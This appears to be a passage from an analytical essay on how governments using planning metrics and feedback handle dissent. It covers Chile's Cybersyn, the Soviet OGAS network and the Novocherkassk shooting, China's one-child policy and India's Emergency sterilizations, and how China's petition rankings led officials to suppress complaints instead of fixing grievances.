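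Beer also wanted workers to build the factory models, because nobody knew a plant better than "the man whose life is spent working in it". The engineers had instructions to cooperate with workers' committees, but many talked down to the workers or dealt only with managers. Most workers never heard of Cybersyn. An exception was the appliance maker MADEMSA, where employees based bonuses on the production figures. The factory dropped the system when its government-appointed manager left.

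In March 1972 Beer proposed another safeguard, Project Cyberfolk. A representative sample of homes would get meters, and people watching a political speech on television would use them to show how pleased or displeased they were. Beer believed this would help the government respond quickly to public demands instead of repressing opposition. The team built only a handful of prototypes.

It is hard to know whether the meters would have helped. They could have shown that viewers disliked a speech about food prices, but not whether they wanted lower prices, higher wages or a different president. The tax planner in *LLM Economist* had the same problem when it learned only whether each worker was satisfied. And viewers would have answered honestly only if they trusted that nobody could trace the signal to their house.

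### The truck owners' strike

In October 1972, a trucking association with 40,000 members went on strike because the government planned a state-owned rival. Shopkeepers, bank clerks, professional associations and some students and peasants joined in. The strikers refused to carry food or fuel and blocked roads, sometimes violently. The US government gave them substantial financial support. If the strike had gone on long enough, it could have brought Allende down.

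Flores set up a command center in the presidential palace and connected it by telex to others for transport, energy, food supplies and so on. The network carried about 2,000 messages a day, reporting which roads were open and which places were short of fuel. Gustavo Silva, an energy official at CORFO, told Medina that it let the government coordinate 200 loyal trucks against the strike. This is one participant's recollection from three decades later, and 200 trucks can't have replaced the tens of thousands on strike. The *Project Cybersyn* entry points out that the effort apparently didn't use Cyberstride or the operations room, and that ordinary telegrams would have worked as well. But it agrees with Medina that the network gave the government more time.

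Flores and his team handled the strike much as the bakery manager did. They tried to keep deliveries close to normal, and their messages were about trucks and roads, not about whether the truck owners had a point. Almost any government would do the same if its cities were running out of food. Rerouting trucks also isn't suppression as defined here, because it makes a strike less effective without making it riskier or less visible. The government did take other steps that count as suppression, none of which required Cybersyn. It declared a state of emergency in much of the country, arrested strike leaders and made radio stations carry an official broadcast.

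The strike ended in early November through a political compromise. Allende brought three senior military officers into his cabinet and temporarily appeased the conservatives, though he did not abandon his program. The strikers therefore used politics to reach the people who set the target, since the telex network had no channel for their demands.

The strike changed the views of the men who had built the system. Flores, who soon became economy minister, decided that technology could do little about inflation, hoarding or the threat of a coup. Beer concluded that Chile needed more cybernetics and drew up plans that went far beyond factories. Medina sees a basic flaw in the model, which tracked materials and finished goods but did not account for workers' ability to criticize and resist the state.

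When truck owners struck again in August 1973, the government used the network once more. According to Medina's *Project Cybersyn*, the network could not stop attacks on the trucks, buses and trains that kept running. By the middle of the month, 20 people had died.

### Beer, Espejo and their critics

In early 1973 the British and Chilean press described Cybersyn as a machine for controlling people. *The Observer* ran the headline "Chile Run by Computer". *New Scientist* warned that, if the project succeeded, Beer would have created "one of the most powerful weapons in history". The Chilean magazine *Qué Pasa* told its readers that the government controlled them by computer.

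Medina (2015), in *Rethinking algorithmic regulation*, calls such criticism overstated. That seems right, since the system received only ten to twelve figures a day from each factory and often processed them too late. She argues that these limits even protected workers, because the state couldn't see most of what happened in a factory. That protection came largely from weak equipment, and cheap sensors and computing have since removed it.

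A more serious criticism is that Cybersyn did not decentralize anything. Medina cites a 1981 paper by Werner Ulrich, who argued that the system benefited the state more than the workers. The *Project Cybersyn* entry describes it as an early "dashboard" and says it is nonsense to call it a decentralized planning system. One computer did all the calculations, and when it detected a problem, managers and officials had to find the solution. Tomás Kohn, who modeled textile factories for the project, wrote to Beer in April 1973 that he had seen no manager motivated by the central idea. He thought people accepted the work because it gave them better tools for traditional management.

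Beer shared some of these worries. That same month, he wrote that his tools "could become instruments of oppression" if officials adopted them without the reorganization he wanted. The repressive governments of Brazil and South Africa had already invited him to build similar systems. He defended his work by arguing that somebody would use cybernetics anyway. Munger (2023), in *The Tragedy of Stafford Beer*, quotes him asking whether people should "wait for someone malevolent to take it over and enslave us". Beer wanted well-meaning people to use cybernetics first and design a society that had "liberty as its output".

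The phrase, though attractive, treats liberty as an output for a controller to adjust. A government that thinks this way can decide that the country has enough liberty, or that bread is more urgent this month. Beer would have objected that a system without liberty cannot adapt and will eventually fail. Even if he was right, the government would have plenty of time to arrest people before that happened.

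Espejo defends the project on other grounds, arguing that its great contribution was Beer's theory of organization, not the equipment, and that critics wrongly judge the theory by shortcomings from the project's hurried last months. On his reading, the theory favors self-organization at the lowest possible level, and hierarchy is a poor way to manage complexity. This is a fair defense of the theory, but it does little to defend the system Chile built, in which Espejo himself received the early warnings meant for the factories. In May 1973 he wrote to Beer that ideological problems were secondary in the short term and that the team could model practical economic ones. Beer grew frustrated with what he saw as Espejo's technocratic leanings.

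The management scholar Rod Thomas applied a test from political philosophy to Allende's government, which used Beer's theory, and concluded that its leaders were not hostile to political freedom or democracy. The record mostly supports him. Opposition parties held a majority in Congress throughout Allende's presidency and won about 55 percent of the vote in March 1973. Courts ruled against the government. Opposition newspapers, some of which took American money, attacked it constantly, and *Qué Pasa* published its article on Cybersyn. In August 1973 the lower house accused the government of ignoring court rulings and harassing the press, but Allende never closed Congress or canceled an election.

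The armed forces overthrew President Salvador Allende on September 11, 1973. General Augusto Pinochet's dictatorship killed or forcibly disappeared more than 3,000 people and tortured tens of thousands. Officers questioned members of the Cybersyn team about the system, lost interest and dismantled the operations room. The worst repression in modern Chilean history therefore came from a regime with no interest in cybernetic planning.

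Allende's government in Chile used some coercion in an emergency, but it did not go on to silence its opponents, and Cybersyn did not push it to do so. Because the project was unfinished, it is poor evidence about how a completed system would have worked under a government that no court or congress could check. It is better evidence that safeguards can fail even when planners sincerely want to limit their own power, since Cybersyn's main safeguard broke down in everyday use without anyone repealing it.

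### Glushkov's network

The Soviet Union had no elected opposition or independent press, and its cyberneticians wanted far more data than Beer did. Buckermann's *On Socialist Cybernetics* connects both countries' projects to Friedrich Engels's prediction that the "administration of things" would replace the government of persons.

Viktor Glushkov, a mathematician who directed the Institute of Cybernetics in Kyiv, began promoting a national computer network in 1962. The full plan became known as OGAS, from the Russian for a national automated system. *How Not to Network a Nation* (Peters, 2016) describes three levels: a main center in Moscow, as many as 200 centers in large cities, and up to 20,000 terminals in factories and other workplaces. Moscow would decide who could use the network, but authorized users could then contact each other directly. Glushkov also hoped to replace cash with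 electronic payments, but he dropped the idea from the proposal after being warned that it was too controversial.

The state never built the network. Slava Gerovitch (2008) argues in *InterNyet* that the obstacles were mainly political. Ministries drew power from the information they controlled and did not want to share it. Factory managers had reason to fear a network that could expose padded reports and hidden stocks. The Central Statistical Administration and the Ministry of Finance fought over who would run the project. In October 1970 the Politburo, the party's top committee, considered the plan while its two strongest potential supporters, Leonid Brezhnev and Alexei Kosygin, were away. The finance minister, Vasily Garbuzov, argued for a much more modest plan, and the Politburo approved separate computer centers without a network to connect them. Ministries then built their own systems,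 many of which could not exchange data.

Anatoly Kitov, an army engineer and an earlier advocate, had fared worse. In 1959 he proposed that the military share its computers with civilian planners, and he criticized the Defense Ministry for using them badly. The ministry rejected the plan, and Kitov lost his post and his party membership. He was not a dissident and wanted the state to plan more effectively, but his superiors punished him for pointing out a fault in their work.

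Because OGAS never operated, nobody knows whether it would have made Soviet planners more responsive or just better at enforcing the plan. Its failure shows that a dictatorship's leaders can be weak against their own officials. Ministers blocked Glushkov for years by protecting their budgets, a form of resistance unavailable to ordinary workers.

### Novocherkassk

The Soviet government treated protest as a disturbance even without a computer network. In 1962, the year Glushkov began his campaign, meat and butter were scarce. The state wanted to pay farms more so that they would produce more, and to cover the cost it raised shop prices on June 1 by about 30 percent for meat and 25 percent for butter. The policy was economically defensible and might have given Soviet consumers more meat, but nobody had consulted them.

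Managers at the electric locomotive factory in Novocherkassk, in southern Russia, had recently cut piece rates by as much as 30 percent. Workers now faced higher prices on lower pay. When they complained, the director reportedly told them to eat liver pies instead of meat. They stopped work and blocked a railway line.

The next day, thousands marched to the party's headquarters, many carrying red flags and portraits of Lenin. Several of the country's top leaders had flown in, but they did not come out to meet the crowd. General Matvei Shaposhnikov refused to use his tanks against the marchers. Other troops opened fire outside the headquarters and killed about two dozen people. The authorities secretly buried the bodies in scattered cemeteries and made witnesses promise silence. Courts treated the alleged ringleaders as bandits, and the state executed seven people and imprisoned around a hundred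 more. Most Soviet citizens learned of the shooting only in the late 1980s. Samuel Baron (2001) reconstructs the events in *Bloody Saturday in the Soviet Union*.

The party had banned organized opposition decades earlier, so the Soviet case isn't an example of the drift either, but it shows what can happen to a protest when protesters have no legal way to change the target. The Chilean truck owners had parties in Congress, newspapers and eventually a cabinet that included people they trusted. The Novocherkassk workers could not vote out the government, sue it or form an independent union, so they had little choice but to block the railway and march, and officials could then describe them as criminals.

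After the shooting, the leadership kept the new prices but did not dare to raise the basic state prices of meat and milk again for almost thirty years. It funded ever larger subsidies to hold them down, while shoppers stood in line for meat that the shops often did not have. The workers' protest had changed policy, but the leaders had learned from it only that higher prices were dangerous. Because they had made the subject unmentionable, nobody could openly discuss whether the strikers had wanted cheap meat that people could not find.

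## Birth planning in China and India

Song Jian studied cybernetics in the Soviet Union and worked on missile guidance before he applied the same mathematics to births. His calculations helped persuade the Chinese Communist Party in 1980 to ask nearly every couple to stop at one child. India's government had already run a shorter and more frantic campaign, sterilizing about eight million people in a year. Leaders in both countries set numerical targets and promised that fewer births would make people better off, and both campaigns met widespread resistance. Indian voters removed their government in March 1977, while China kept its one-child limit, with many exceptions, until the end of 2015.

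### Song Jian's model

Deng Xiaoping's government wanted income per person to reach $1,000 by the year 2000, a goal it later cut to $800. According to *China's Population Policy In Historical Context* (White, 2016), a group of leading scientists announced in 1979 that meeting the income goal required holding the population to 1.2 billion. A per-person target gives planners a reason to want fewer people. A national income of $960 billion is $800 per person with a population of 1.2 billion, but $686 with 1.4 billion. The real difference would be smaller because the extra people would also work. But this measure doesn't count a couple's wish for a second child.

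Song's team started with the number of people of each age and sex, the death rate at each age, and the ages at which women have children. For each future year, the program made everyone a year older, subtracted the expected deaths and added the births:

births = *β* × Σ *h*(*a*)*W*(*a*)

*W*(*a*) is the number of women aged *a*, *h*(*a*) is the share of a typical woman's children born when she is that age, and *β* is the average number of children per woman over a lifetime. Suppose there are 10 million women at each age from 20 to 29, and they spread their childbearing evenly over those ten years. If *β* is 2, they have 20 million babies a year, and if *β* is 1, they have 10 million. An engineer would call *β* the control variable, like the setting an operator adjusts to keep a missile on course, but couples normally choose how many children they have.

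As a forecasting method this is ordinary demography. The data were poor, since China had not held a census since 1964, and White calls them "faulty and inadequate". But the projections impressed people. By the account of Guo, Yi and Zhang (2026), in *From Birth Control to Pronatalism*, Song and his colleague Li Guangyuan presented six scenarios at a population conference in Chengdu in 1979, and social scientists with cautious, qualitative theories could not compete with them. Figures that the team published early in 1980 include these:

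| Children per woman | Projected population in 2080 |
|---|---|
| 3.0 | 4.3 billion |
| 2.3 | 2.1 billion |
| 2.0 | 1.5 billion |
| 1.5 | 0.8 billion |
| 1.0 | 0.4 billion |

The table gives no basis for choosing a row, so Song's group also calculated an "optimum" population for about 2080, using assumptions about food, water and economic growth a century ahead. Whyte, Wang and Cai (2015), in *Challenging Myths About China's One-Child Policy*, report that the optimum was 700 million or less and that, by the group's calculations, reaching it required a fertility rate closer to one child per woman than two. Whyte and his colleagues call these claims pseudoscientific.

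Even if one accepts the optimum, it does not require a one-child rule for everyone. Judging from the table, an average of about 1.4 children would have brought the population close to 700 million by 2080 while letting four couples in ten have a second child. The team projected a population of about 1.22 billion in 2000 at a fertility rate of 2.0, which would also have nearly met the shorter-term goal. Greenhalgh (2003), in *Science, Modernity, and the Making of China's One‐Child Policy*, argues that the scientists constructed both the "population crisis" and the "only solution" and presented them as objective numbers.

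Sources disagree about where Song got the idea. The science writer Matt Ridley, retelling Greenhalgh's research, says Song heard about *The Limits to Growth*, a 1972 book that predicted collapse from overpopulation, over a beer with a Dutch control theorist at a 1978 congress in Helsinki. A blog post, *Pixie Dust and Overpopulation*, objects that Song's name does not appear in the congress proceedings. The more important dispute is over how much Song influenced the decision. In *Missile Science, Population Science*, Greenhalgh (2005) credits him with persuading China's leaders that his solution was the only way out. Whyte and his coauthors give him a smaller part, because the leaders were already considering a one-child limit in 1978 and Song's projections gave them a scientific-sounding reason for it. The second view fits the dates better, but a computer projection can still make leaders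 much surer of a policy they already lean toward.

In September 1980 the Chinese Communist Party published an open letter asking its members to have only one child. The letter acknowledged worries about an aging population and suggested that a different policy might be possible in thirty years.

### Ma Yinchu and Liang Zhongtang

The economist Ma Yinchu, president of Peking University, called for late marriage and contraception in the *People's Daily* in July 1957. He especially wanted contraception to spare women from abortions. According to Guo and his coauthors, Mao Zedong opposed Ma's theory, the party ran a nationwide campaign against it, and Ma had to resign in 1960. Many Chinese later blamed this episode for the country's rapid population growth. According to a newspaper headline in August 1979, the party had wrongly criticized one man and got 300 million more births as a result.

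Whyte and colleagues think it is a myth that silencing Ma stopped birth control for twenty years. Mao had complained in 1957 that humankind was "completely incapable of managing itself" and suggested a ministry of birth control. Ma was never condemned as a rightist, he was already 78 when he left his post, and voluntary birth control work expanded again in the early 1960s. They are probably right, but Ma still lost a public argument because the party intervened in it, and other economists would have noticed.

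Shortly after the party admitted that it had been wrong to silence one population expert, it ignored another. Liang Zhongtang, a farmer's son without a university degree, taught at a party school in Shanxi province, where his superiors had assigned him to lecture officials on family planning. At the Chengdu conference he proposed letting couples have two children if they married late and waited several years between births. He supported population control, but he expected villagers to resist a one-child limit because they needed children for farm work and support in old age. He also worried that the population would age. Nobody at the meeting spoke for or against his proposal, according to Sixth Tone's *Pioneer of Two-Child Policy Ignored for Three Decades*.

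The party did not suppress Liang as it had suppressed Ma. He kept his job and his freedom and could argue his case inside the party, but its leaders could ignore it without consequences for themselves.

### The campaign of 1983

Villagers resisted the birth limits. Economic reform had given land back to households, which made children more useful as workers just as the government was trying to reduce births. In the fall of 1982, Hu Yaobang, the party's general secretary, declared that the party would devote January and February 1983 to enforcing the limits. Riley (2017) reports in *The Experiment of Eight Million People* that the government sent 1.37 million propagandists and 138,000 doctors and nurses to the countryside. Its directive left out the usual warning against coercion.

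The health ministry's statistics for 1983 show 20.7 million sterilizations, 14.4 million abortions and 17.8 million insertions of intrauterine devices. (Riley says that more than 20 million sterilizations took place in two months, but the ministry's total covers the whole year.) Local officials had quotas for operations, and many filled them with women who had finished having children and were already using contraception reliably. These operations counted toward the quotas but prevented few births or none. The quotas were an especially bad proxy measure because meeting them could do people permanent harm.

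Some women left their villages until their babies were born. Families bribed officials for permits, and some attacked or killed the people enforcing the policy. Some families killed newborn daughters, because couples allowed only one child often wanted a son. Village officials who shared their neighbors' views reported false numbers. Most of this was evasion or violence rather than dissent, but villagers had few legal ways to object.

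China's leaders corrected part of this brutal policy within about a year, without an election or a free press, because they feared losing control of the countryside. The minister in charge, Qian Xinzhong, lost his post by the end of 1983, the same year in which the United Nations gave its first population award to him and Indira Gandhi. In April 1984 the party issued Document 7, which let more rural couples have a second child. Officials called this "opening a small hole to close a big one." Over the next few years most provinces settled on a rule allowing a second child if the first was a girl. Millions of people had already undergone surgery before the policy changed, and the leaders kept the power to tighten the rules again.

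They soon used it. Births rose in the mid-1980s, largely because the huge generation born in the 1960s had reached childbearing age. Qian's successor, Wang Wei, lost his job over the increase. In 1991 the government adopted a "one-vote veto", which barred officials who missed their birth target from promotion even if they had met every economic goal.

### The Yicheng trial

Document 7 gave Liang another chance. He had written to the leadership early in 1984, arguing that a two-child policy with late marriage could also keep the population within 1.2 billion. Hu Yaobang, who had ordered the 1983 campaign, and Premier Zhao Ziyang took an interest. When months passed without action, Liang wrote again. In July 1985, Yicheng, a mostly rural county in Shanxi, began to let farming couples have two children.

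The rules were still strict. Rural women could have a first child at 24 and a second at 30, had to wait three years past the legal marriage age to marry, and had to accept sterilization after the second birth. According to The Christian Science Monitor's *Chinese county reins in birth-rate*, couples in the 2000s who had their second baby too soon paid about a fifth of a year's income for each year they were early. Many ignored the schedule at first, and more than half of second children in the trial's first decade were born without a permit.

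Yicheng's population grew 20.7 percent between 1982 and 2000, compared with 25.5 percent for the whole country. Liang concluded that his policy had limited growth as effectively as the one-child rule. The comparison is weak evidence for this, because Yicheng may have differed from other places in ways unrelated to its birth policy. Liang had chosen the county partly because local people welcomed the trial.

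Qin and Wang (2017), in *Too early or too late*, made a fairer comparison. They combined other Shanxi counties, all under the one-child policy, into a weighted average whose birth rate had closely followed Yicheng's before 1985, then compared the two in later years. They found no effect through 1990, but in the 2000 and 2010 censuses Yicheng had about two more births a year per 1,000 people than the weighted average. Qin and Wang regard this difference as an upper limit on the effect of the two-child rule. In a county of 311,000 people, it amounts to roughly 620 more babies a year. This supports Liang's main point, although it is less favorable than his claim that the trial had no significant effect on population.

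Yicheng also had fewer surplus men. China Daily (2013) reported 101.6 men for every 100 women in the county, compared with 105.2 nationally. Dozens of other places tried similar policies, but the central government ended most of them in the late 1980s. It made little use of the evidence it had gathered over those years that a milder rule would work.

### Why the policy lasted so long

The one-vote veto gave officials a strong reason to hide births, which later made it harder for the government to see that it had succeeded. Surveys in 1991 and 1992 found fertility rates of 1.65 and 1.52 children per woman, well below the roughly 2.1 needed to keep a population stable. Experts assumed that officials and parents had concealed many babies, as they often had before. A government-convened panel estimated fertility at about 1.8 for the decade and warned that births could rebound.

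In 2004 the demographer Guo Zhigang argued from census data that China's fertility rate had fallen below 1.5 births per woman by the late 1990s. Most other demographers disagreed, but later research confirmed his finding. Guo and colleagues say that the mistake delayed a change of policy by more than ten years. China's leaders had the problem of rulers who punish bad news, and by then they distrusted good news too. Open debate among demographers was not enough to solve this, since Guo could publish and most experts still got the rate wrong.

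Fear of a rebound also shaped the last stage. One research team predicted that if every couple could have two children from 2012, births would peak at almost 50 million a year. The government therefore began more narrowly in 2013, allowing two children for couples in which one partner was an only child. When it let all couples have two children from January 2016, births rose only to about 18 million a year. It allowed three children in 2021 and has since begun paying parents, but births fell below eight million in 2025.

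The one-child policy probably achieved much less than its supporters claim. Fertility fell from about six children per woman in 1970 to 2.7 or 2.8 by the end of the decade, before the policy began. Whyte and colleagues calculate that at least 70 percent of the decline since 1970 came in the 1970s. They also reject the official claim that the policy prevented 400 million births, because the government got the figure by extending the slow trend of the 1950s and 1960s in a straight line, ignoring that economic growth would also have reduced births.

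But the early decline also involved coercion. A 1970s campaign called "later, longer, fewer" used birth quotas, checks on women's menstrual cycles and pressure to abort. The timing of the decline also doesn't settle how much the one-child policy added. SCCEI's *Fertility Fell Sharply in China Recent Decades* summarizes a 2025 study by the economists Hongbin Li and Xinzheng Shi that attributes 38 percent of the fertility decline to the policy. An estimate of the policy's effect can be larger than the share of the decline that came after 1980, because it also includes any rebound in births that the policy prevented.

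### India's Emergency

In India, the repression began before the birth targets. On June 12, 1975, a court in Allahabad overturned Prime Minister Indira Gandhi's election to parliament because of campaign violations. On June 25 the president, at her request, declared a state of emergency. Police arrested opposition leaders overnight, and officials cut the power to newspaper presses in Delhi. Censors then reviewed what papers could print. The government gave foreign correspondents who refused to sign a censorship agreement 24 hours to leave, according to the BBC's *Indira Gandhi's Emergency*. Two months later Gandhi told the American network NBC, "I have no more powers than I had before", as quoted by the historian Ramachandra Guha in *Indira Gandhi and the Indian Emergency* (2000).

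Indira Gandhi appears to have been protecting her position when she declared the Emergency. She said she was saving the country from disorder and announced a program against poverty, but she silenced her opponents when a court threatened her job, not when they delayed a reform. The Emergency therefore did not begin as an example of welfare-maximizing government sliding into suppressing dissent.

The sterilization drive fits the idea better. India had run a family planning program since the 1950s, and many officials sincerely believed that population growth kept people poor. In April 1976 the government announced a tougher policy that tied some federal aid to the states' results and let states make sterilization compulsory. Gandhi's younger son Sanjay, who held no government office, pressed state leaders to sterilize more people, and they competed to promise higher numbers. Some states withheld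 pay from teachers who did not bring in enough people for surgery. Others required sterilization certificates for licenses or housing. In November 1976 police surrounded the village of Uttawar, in Haryana, and took away hundreds of men. Doctors then sterilized many of them.

The next government set up a commission under J. C. Shah, a retired chief justice, which counted 8.1 million sterilizations in the year to March 1977, nearly double the official target and about three times the previous year's total. Most of the patients were men. The commission also recorded 1,774 deaths connected with the operations during the Emergency. Cash payments and ordinary demand account for some of the sterilizations, but the sudden jump is hard to explain without coercion.

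Protests broke out in several northern towns, and police fired on crowds in Muzaffarnagar in October 1976. Newspapers could not report such events freely, so a family in another state, or a member of parliament who wanted to object, would have had trouble learning that the same thing was happening elsewhere.

On January 18, 1977, Gandhi called an election. She released most opposition leaders and relaxed censorship. In March her Congress party fell from the 352 seats it had won in 1971 to 154, and she and Sanjay lost their own races. The Emergency ended on March 21, after 21 months. The new government rejected compulsory sterilization, and the number of operations fell below one million the following year.

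Congress won none of the 85 seats in Uttar Pradesh, one of the states where officials had used the most coercion, but it took 41 of 42 in Andhra Pradesh, in the south. Sterilization very likely explains part of this difference. It is hard to say how much, because the opposition was also stronger in the north and the government had arrested more people there.

### Did censorship mislead Gandhi?

A popular explanation for why Gandhi called the election is that she had silenced the press so thoroughly that she believed she would win. Her aide R. K. Dhawan supported part of this explanation decades later, recalling in Millennium Post's *Indira had ordered for polls in 1977 on intelligence report prediction* that she trusted an Intelligence Bureau report predicting she would win a majority, and that a political ally predicted 340 seats.

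Dhawan was close to the decision, but he was also defending her reputation. Even if he is right about the report, censorship may not have caused the error, since governments with a free press also misjudge elections. The officers may have told her what she wanted to hear, or citizens may have hidden their opinions from the officers, and a free press would have helped with both problems. But the forecast may also have been reasonable when she received it. Jagjivan Ram, a senior minister with a large following among the lowest castes, left her government on February 2, after she had called the vote, and the divided opposition had only just united.

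Open's *Why Did Indira Gandhi Call for Elections in January 1977?* lists the intelligence forecast, foreign pressure and resistance by the RSS, a Hindu nationalist organization, among several theories, and argues that each has major flaws. Gandhi may have wanted to restore her standing as a democrat or to win approval while the economy was doing well. She could have had these motives and still been overconfident. Censorship probably made her more optimistic, but nobody has shown that she would otherwise have put off the election.

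By one account, she learned little from the result. After she returned to power in 1980, she told the head of the BBC that she had never lost the people's support and that rumors, many of them spread by the BBC, had misled them.

### How far the comparison goes

India's government stopped the worst abuses within about a year of adopting the tougher policy, while China took thirty-five years to abandon the one-child limit. Elections don't deserve all the credit for this difference, because the Chinese government ended its harshest sterilization campaign almost as quickly as India stopped its worst abuses. The limit itself lasted for decades, but India never had a national limit of that kind to repeal.

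Even after the vote, later Indian governments went back to numerical targets and sterilized mostly women, usually relying on payments instead of police. The central government dropped its targets in 1996, but some states kept their own. In 2014, more than a dozen women died after operations at sterilization camps in Chhattisgarh. The vote protected people from mass compulsion, especially men in the north who had seen it, but did less for poor women who agreed to surgery under pressure.

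China's state also had far more power to enforce birth limits than India's. The Communist Party had members in every village, and in the cities employers controlled housing, health care and jobs, so officials could check on women every month or quarter and punish a couple for years. India had to rely on teachers, police and local clerks to find people for a one-time sterilization. Its government might have given up on a permanent limit even without an election, because it could not enforce one.

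Federalism also made a difference. Indian states ran the health services, so the drive was severe in some states and mild in others, and voters could compare them. Chinese provinces also had different rules, but their officials all answered to the same party. India also had experienced opposition parties and a generation of competitive elections to return to. A country without these would not gain them just by scheduling a vote.

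The greatest weakness in the comparison is that Gandhi chose to hold the election. Her parliament had extended its own term twice, and she could have waited until 1978. During the sterilization drive, Indians had no national vote, no free press and little help from the courts, much like the Chinese in 1983. The election could correct the policy only because Gandhi, who was responsible for it, allowed the vote and accepted the result.

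## When complaints are counted against those who govern

Indira Gandhi learned from an election what voters thought of the sterilization drive. Governments that don't hold competitive elections often count complaints instead, which can be useful. If 400 people travel to the capital to complain about officials in one province and only 40 come from another of the same size, the first province probably has worse officials. But if the government rewards officials for a low count, they can earn the reward by stopping people from complaining, even if nobody involved dislikes criticism or thinks it dangerous.

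### How complaints fall while grievances rise

Suppose two counties each have 1,000 people with a serious grievance, and 30 percent of them take it to the national capital. The next year, the leader of the first county fixes some of the problems and tells people how to complain about the rest. The leader of the second ignores the problems and posts police at the bus station.

| | Each county, last year | First county, this year | Second county, this year |
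|---|---|---|---|
| People with a grievance | 1,000 | 800 | 1,500 |
| Share who reach the capital | 30% | 50% | 8% |
| Recorded complaints | 300 | 400 | 120 |

Recorded complaints rise by a third in the county that is improving and fall by 60 percent in the one that is getting worse. A planner who sincerely wants people to have fewer grievances, but sees only the bottom row, will promote the leader of the worsening county and tell others to copy him.

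The number of recorded complaints is the number of grievances multiplied by the share that people manage to register. It is a good measure of grievances only while that share stays the same, and local officials can often change the share more cheaply than they can solve the problems. *Petitioning Beijing* (Li, Liu and O'Brien, 2012) describes a man from Jilin, in northeastern China, who wanted a refund of 20,000 yuan for retirement insurance that his mother had been misled into buying. The city government admitted that his request was not unreasonable, but refused because tens of thousands of other retirees could have asked for the same, and refunding even 20,000 of them would have cost 400 million yuan. Beijing police officers said local officials paid bribes of 2,000 to 40,000 yuan per person to keep petitioners out of the records.

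### China's petition rankings

For centuries, Chinese subjects could bypass local officials and appeal to the emperor, and the Communist Party adapted the custom in 1951. Its offices for "letters and visits" now exist at every level of government. In *China's Citizen Complaint System* (2010), a roundtable published by the Congressional-Executive Commission on China, the legal scholar Carl Minzner summarized his 2006 and 2009 articles on the system. He said that offices at county level and above received about 11.5 million petitions in 2003, roughly twice the number of court cases. He cited a Chinese study which found that officials addressed fewer than 0.2 percent of individual petitions. In his view, national leaders use the system mainly to learn what is happening and to monitor their subordinates.

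Petitioning surged in the summer of 2003, after Hu Jintao and Wen Jiabao took over the leadership and promised to care for people whom economic reform had left behind. They were fairly welcoming at first. In early 2004, the central government asked the city of Beijing to subsidize free bus rides for petitioners visiting the ministries. But many petitioners got no useful answer and tried harder to attract attention by climbing lampposts in Tiananmen Square or pretending to storm the gates of government buildings. The authorities called this "non-normal petitioning". In September 2004, they opened a holding center, Majialou, and told local governments to collect their own petitioners.

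Some local officials ignored the order, or picked petitioners up and released them as soon as they had left the building. But in late 2004, a central committee began circulating a monthly table ranking the provinces by their number of cases at Majialou. A bad ranking could spoil a provincial leader's chance of promotion, so nearly every province began ranking its prefectures, and the pressure spread down to the counties. In some places, failing to keep petitioners away from Beijing could cancel out a county leader's other achievements, just as missing a birth quota could. Minzner reports that officials in Anhui province received a warning if a group of 20 or more went to Beijing and a suspension if the group had at least 30.

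The rankings may have begun as something milder. According to SHINE's *Make your plea*, the national petition bureau had planned only to criticize officials who handled complaints badly.

Local governments sent "retrievers" to catch petitioners before they could register. Li and colleagues report that some retrievers disguised themselves as petitioners and listened for people with accents from their own province. Retrievers often locked the people they caught in unofficial "black jails", many in the basements of provincial offices in Beijing. Retrievers from different provinces paid each other to beat people up, so that victims would not recognize their attackers and sue. When asked whether this was legal, a retriever from Henan answered, "This is just like birth control. Who cares anything about the law?"

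In August 2012 the authorities in Yongzhou, a city in Hunan, sent Tang Hui to a labor camp for 18 months. Criminals had repeatedly raped her daughter and forced her into prostitution at the age of 11, and Tang had accused the police of falsifying evidence to shorten their sentences. Yongzhou had warned its counties and villages that they would lose points if complaints reached the city or Beijing. The authorities released Tang after eight days because of media pressure.

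The number of registered petitions fell for the first time at the end of 2006. According to long-time petitioners and the police, about two-thirds fewer petitioners were living in Beijing by the end of 2008 than in 2004. Li and colleagues attribute this to repression and to officials sabotaging the records, and do not suggest that people had less to complain about. They interviewed only 36 people, 30 of them petitioners, but they also used internal documents in which officials discuss the pressure openly. In one, two county officials in Henan call paying to delete registrations "purchasing stability".

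The rankings were not the only cause, though. Retrievers were already at work in the late 1990s. Local officials also had their own reasons to stop petitioners, many of whom had come to Beijing to accuse them of corruption. By 2006, central leaders were also threatening local leaders with dismissal or prosecution if they failed to contain non-normal petitioning. The best evidence that the ranking itself mattered is that many local officials did not take Majialou seriously until the monthly tables appeared.

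The rankings also helped some petitioners. In 2006, after losing a court case over unpaid wages, 70 migrant workers in Anhui surrounded the provincial party headquarters. The province's leaders arranged compensation the next day. Minzner argues that the targets gave citizens a way to pressure officials, but mainly if they could threaten a large protest. This gave people a reason to cause the disorder that officials were supposed to prevent.

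### After the national ranking ended

The petition bureau stopped compiling the monthly table in March 2013, when the new leadership under Xi Jinping took office, according to the South China Morning Post's *Controversial list of 'illegal' petitioners is halted*. Li Gao, a deputy director of the bureau, confirmed the change at a news conference that November (news report reposted by 64tianwang, 2013). A petition official in western China told reporters that he could now concentrate on handling complaints instead of stemming them.

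Other places kept ranking. In May 2013 the party secretary of Hefei, the capital of Anhui, proposed a monthly table for the city's own counties and districts. Leaders of the two worst would be called in for "tea", a euphemism for a reprimand, and could lose their posts after three months ranked worst. In a newspaper column translated by the human rights group Dui Hua, Yao Wenhui complained that superiors judged officials by how many petitioners they "resolve" rather than how many problems. Yao also predicted that interception would outlast the rankings, because local governments would still not want to be exposed.

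State media later announced that petitions had fallen by a quarter between 2013 and 2016. Mai, a reporter for the South China Morning Post, noted that the bureau gave the percentage without the underlying numbers. The government had been steering disputes into the courts and had arrested many of the lawyers who helped people bring them. The percentage alone doesn't show whether the drop reflects better courts, fewer lawyers or a different way of sorting the paperwork.

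The treatment of petitioners changed, but it improved only partly. *Stability justice* (2024), a study of published judgments and interviews with judges and prosecutors, finds that local governments gradually replaced violence with greater use of the criminal courts. Petitioners accused of threatening stability spend longer in detention before trial than other defendants. Prosecution is better than a beating, but a court sentence is harder to expose as abuse.

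*Mechanical Responsiveness* (Hu, Gong and Zhao, 2025) studies a city district where people can complain by phone app and the government now scores officials on speed, response rates, repeat complaints and public satisfaction. This improves on counting petitioners, because officials get no credit for a complaint that never arrives, but they can still get credit for an empty answer. The annual completion rate was 91 percent, and a local official explained that "completion" usually meant telling petitioners the outcome, whether or not they got what they had asked for.

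Hu and colleagues sorted 861 published cases and found that the government had directly dealt with 31 percent. That figure includes simple questions, such as how to get health insurance for a newborn, and falls to about 23 percent without them. Residents who asked the government to remove chemical plants that gave off toxic gas received a reply about a housing project for farmers. The district chose which cases to publish and almost never included disputes over demolished homes, so the true record is probably worse.

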